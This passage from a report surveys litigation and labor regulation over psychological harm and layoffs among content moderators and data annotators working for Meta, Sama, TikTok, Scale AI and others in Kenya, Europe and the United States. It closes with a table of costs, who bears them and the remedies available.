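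Meta first argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because its companies are based in the United States and Ireland and do no business in Kenya. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, answered that Facebook earns money from Kenyan users and pays Kenya's digital service tax. She also cited an earlier Kenyan case about outsourced workers to argue that a company that assigns and supervises work is liable when the work injures someone.

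In September 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to throw out the claims against Meta (Kenya Law, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*, 2024). The judges held that a trial would have to settle whether Meta did business in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators. The ruling allowed both cases to continue without deciding whether Meta was liable.

The same three judges also ruled against the moderators that day. In June 2023 a lower court had issued interim orders that stopped the redundancies and required Meta and Sama to provide proper psychiatric care. It had also found that Meta was the moderators' principal employer. The Court of Appeal set aside the entire ruling because the lower court had decided disputed facts before hearing the evidence. The companies pointed out that, at that stage, the moderators had submitted only one medical report, for insomnia. The moderators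 submitted the PTSD assessments three months after the appeal judgment.

Accounts of the case often leave out this second judgment. In a 2026 overview, Toussaint Nothias of New York University writes that a judge held Meta to be the moderators' "true employer", but he does not mention that the finding no longer stands. No Kenyan court has yet decided after a trial who employed the moderators.

The two sides tried mediation in 2023, but it failed. Mutemi accused the companies of stalling. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Sama said it had separately reached agreements with about 60 moderators, but the terms do not appear to be public. In February 2026 the labor court postponed another ruling, and the case has still not gone to trial more than four years after Motaung sued.

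Reports differ on how much the moderators are seeking. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) gives $1.6 billion, but Nothias gives 1.6 billion for a fund sought in a different lawsuit, over Facebook's role in ethnic violence in Ethiopia. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* gives 25.9 billion shillings (about $200 million), or exactly 140 million shillings for each of the 185 moderators, including 50 million for mental distress and 20 million for unfair labor practices. The second total is more believable, though it is still over $1 million per person, and Kenyan law normally limits compensation for unfair dismissal to 12 months' pay. That cap does not apply to the moderators' claims that the companies violated their constitutional rights.

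In August 2026, Muthoni reported another suit against Meta and Sama, by 30 former workers. Much of the work they describe is annotation, though the headline calls them moderators. One labeled sexual images and videos and later worked on footage from Meta's smart glasses. He says he was not hired for such material and was given a confidentiality agreement to sign when he objected. The workers want the court to void these agreements and award them 100 million shillings each. At that rate, the reported total of 3.6 billion shillings would cover 36 people rather than 30.

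Even if these workers win, they may have trouble collecting. Time (2026) reported in November that Sama was liquidating and that the company cited the lawsuits. In a liquidation, injured workers compete with other creditors for whatever money is left. If the courts decide that Sama alone was the employer, the moderators could win and receive very little, so whether Meta is liable now matters much more to them.

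### Ghana, Ireland and Spain

After Sama stopped moderating for Facebook, some of the work moved to Majorel in Ghana. In April 2025, the British nonprofit Foxglove and a Ghanaian law firm said they were preparing claims for moderators there, who described depression, insomnia and drug use. Majorel's owner, Teleperformance, disputed the allegations and said it provided psychological support. There appears to have been no judgment since. When a company moves the work to another country, lawyers have to start again in a new legal system, even if the content and the complaints are the same.

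In Ireland, Chris Gray sued Facebook and the vendor CPL in 2019 over PTSD that he attributed to his work as a moderator in Dublin. Other moderators brought similar claims. The Irish claims have an advantage over the Kenyan ones because Facebook can't easily object to an Irish court when its European headquarters is in Dublin. Even so, the cases have moved slowly, and no final judgment seems to be public.

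A Spanish moderator had more success with a simpler approach. In January 2024, a Barcelona court ruled that his mental illness was a work accident rather than an ordinary illness. In Spain, sick pay after a work accident is normally 75 percent of the worker's usual pay base from the first full day of leave. For an ordinary illness, the legal minimum is nothing for the first three days and 60 percent from day 4 to day 20. The ruling moved part of the cost from the worker to an insurer without settling whether Meta was an employer. This kind of insurance could help many moderators sooner than a lawsuit would, but it covers only part of their lost earnings.

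Another Spanish case concerns Telus, which laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. The main unions agreed to a redundancy package, but a smaller union, FIST, asked a court to cancel the layoffs and have the workers rehired. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that, according to FIST, more than half of those laid off had already taken legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in. FIST calls the layoffs retaliation and says that Meta and Telus acted as one corporate network. Meta's lawyer called the relationship "purely commercial". The court heard the case in September 2026 and gave no date for its decision.

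The end of a client's contract is an ordinary business reason for layoffs, and the main unions' agreement makes FIST's case harder. But if courts always accept that reason, a client can end thousands of jobs without having to justify the decision to the workers.

### Contractors who sue Scale AI and similar firms

Many American annotators legally have no employer. Platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier treat them as independent contractors, who generally have no right to a minimum wage, unemployment benefits or workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work.

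Two lawsuits filed in California in December 2024 and January 2025 accuse Scale AI of misclassifying employees as contractors and underpaying them. A similar suit followed in May 2025 against Surge AI, another annotation supplier. These cases are mainly about wages, but a finding that annotators are employees could also help those who become ill. It might also stop some of them from suing for damages, because California employees usually can't sue their employer over an injury that workers' compensation covers.

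A third suit against Scale AI, also from January 2025, is about psychological harm. Six people who had worked on its projects said they had to write and read about suicide, abuse and violence without adequate protection. Scale AI replied that it warns people about sensitive content, lets them opt out at any time and offers wellness programs. The dispute may depend on what happened to workers who opted out. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, a Telus worker said that people who opted out might get no other tasks.

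No court appears to have ruled on whether Scale AI is responsible for these injuries. Labor platforms often require workers to take disputes to private arbitration, which would make a public ruling less likely. The US Department of Labor investigated Scale AI's pay practices but dropped the case in 2025.

### Fired TikTok moderators and the unions

TikTok announced its 2025 London cuts shortly before moderators there were due to vote on union recognition. Some of those it fired say the vote was the reason for the cuts and have taken the company to an employment tribunal. British law treats dismissal for union activity as automatically unfair, so the timing helps their case. TikTok denies the accusation and says it was reorganizing its safety work around AI. If it had both motives, the tribunal would have to decide which was the main one. The former moderators were still pursuing the company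 in November 2026, according to Elton.

If the TikTok moderators won their case, the compensation would mostly be for losing their jobs. A moderator who wanted damages for flashbacks would have to prove that the work caused them and that TikTok failed to take reasonable care.

Moderators in Turkey who reviewed TikTok videos for Telus also blamed dismissals on their union activity, and they sued. In Berlin, TikTok moderators went on strike in July 2025 over plans to replace them. Their union, ver.di, asked for three years' pay as severance and a 12-month extension of notice periods, far more than the law requires. Strikes put less pressure on a company as AI reduces its need for the workers.

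In May 2023, over 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Abdelkadir and colleagues describe the union as an attempt to hold both platforms and vendors accountable. Kenyan annotators have since formed a separate group, the Data Labelers Association. In April 2025, unions from several countries, including Ghana, Kenya, Turkey and the Philippines, started a global alliance of content moderators' unions with the help of UNI Global Union.

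An international alliance makes sense because platforms can move work from a country where moderators organize to one where they don't. The alliance could ask a platform for the same exposure limits in every country. So far it has no agreement that would make a major platform pay for injuries. UNI has had more success with vendors. Teleperformance signed an agreement in 2022 that recognizes workers' right to organize, but an agreement with a vendor doesn't stop a platform from taking its work elsewhere.

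### Rules in force and rules proposed

The EU's Platform Work Directive deals with misclassification. If the facts show that a labor platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also assess whether their automated monitoring endangers workers' mental health. EU countries had to put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. Workers generally have to rely on that national law, so the directive is of limited use to them in any country that missed the deadline.

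The directive could help an annotator in Madrid who gets tasks through an app. It would do much less for a moderator at Telus in Barcelona, who already has an employment contract. Countries must protect people who work for a platform through an intermediary, and may do so by making both companies jointly liable. The requirement applies only if the client counts as a labor platform, and a social network normally does not. The directive does not protect annotators in Kenya, because it covers only work done in the EU.

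The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, could set a standard with wider reach. Its members decided in 2025 to draft a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final vote for June 2026. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, and only in the countries that ratify, so a convention adopted in June 2026 cannot be in force yet. Like the EU directive, it would mainly concern labor platforms, so moderators in vendors' offices might still depend on ordinary employment law.

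Kenya's government has proposed moving liability in the opposite direction, through a 2024 bill to amend the country's business laws that would have made the outsourcing company, not its client, responsible for workers' claims. In December 2024, President William Ruto told the industry that the law had already changed and that nobody would take it to court again. The bill does not appear to have become law, and even if it had, it would not normally cancel claims that workers had already filed. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has effectively put it on Meta's side.

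In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called instead for compensation for affected workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. Kenya has some reason to hesitate, since Meta can send the work elsewhere and Sama's workers have already lost jobs that way. But the proposal to shield clients did not become law, and Meta left Sama after both years of litigation and rapid progress in AI, so it is hard to tell how much liability contributed. Rules that applied in many countries would give clients less reason to move the work.

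### Vendors as employers, and automation as a remedy

Meta's argument that the vendor is the employer has some merit. Sama signed the contracts and told the court that its own managers tracked the moderators' work. Meta said it could not issue Kenyan work permits or change employment contracts it was not a party to. A rule that made every client responsible for every supplier's staff would also be hard to apply, because a company can't supervise the office of each firm that cleans its buildings or answers its phones.

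Content moderation differs from those services because the client supplies the material that causes the injury. Meta also says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide on-site support from trained practitioners, so it already sets some conditions for contractors' staff. A sensible division would make the vendor responsible for what it controls, such as expired permits and canceled breaks. The client would share the cost of injuries from the material and from any quotas it sets. Courts could hold each company liable for the full amount and let the two divide it between them, which would protect workers if the vendor went bankrupt.

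Companies can also argue that automation is the best remedy, because it prevents injuries that money can only partly repair. OpenAI presented AI moderation as relief for moderators, and TikTok says that automation reduces how often its reviewers see distressing footage. Avoiding the injury may be worth more than any settlement to someone who would otherwise have started the job next year. Client liability would give companies more reason to automate, because each person they kept on severe content would cost them more.

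Automation does not help moderators who are already ill. It can make things worse for them, because if they lose their jobs they may also lose their medical cover and access to counselors. Sama offered moderators a year of support after the 2023 redundancies, but the survey of former moderators in Africa found no sign that their distress faded with time. Companies could spend part of what they save through automation on treatment for former workers. Meta reportedly expects to save billions of dollars by replacing moderators, while spending $5,000 on each of the 15,000 reviewers its partners employed in 2022 would cost $75 million.

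### Costs, bearers and remedies

| Cost | Who mostly bears it now | Available remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment during the job | The vendor, up to the limits of its counseling and medical cover, then the worker | Employer's health cover or work injury insurance | Low limits, and distrust of company counselors |
| Treatment after the job | The worker, family and public health services | Injury claim against the vendor or client | Proving the cause, years of delay, and vendors that close |
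| Earnings lost through illness | The worker, partly an insurer where the illness counts as work-related | Sick pay, work injury benefits or damages | Independent contractors usually have no cover |
| Lasting illness | The worker and family | Damages or a settlement fund | No final ruling that a client is liable |
| Redundancy | The vendor or platform pays severance, and the worker bears the remaining loss | Statutory severance, a union agreement or an unfair dismissal claim | Expiring contracts, and clients that can leave |
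| Unpaid work and lost access to a labor platform | The worker | Misclassification suit, or the EU directive for work done in the EU | Arbitration clauses and uneven national law |
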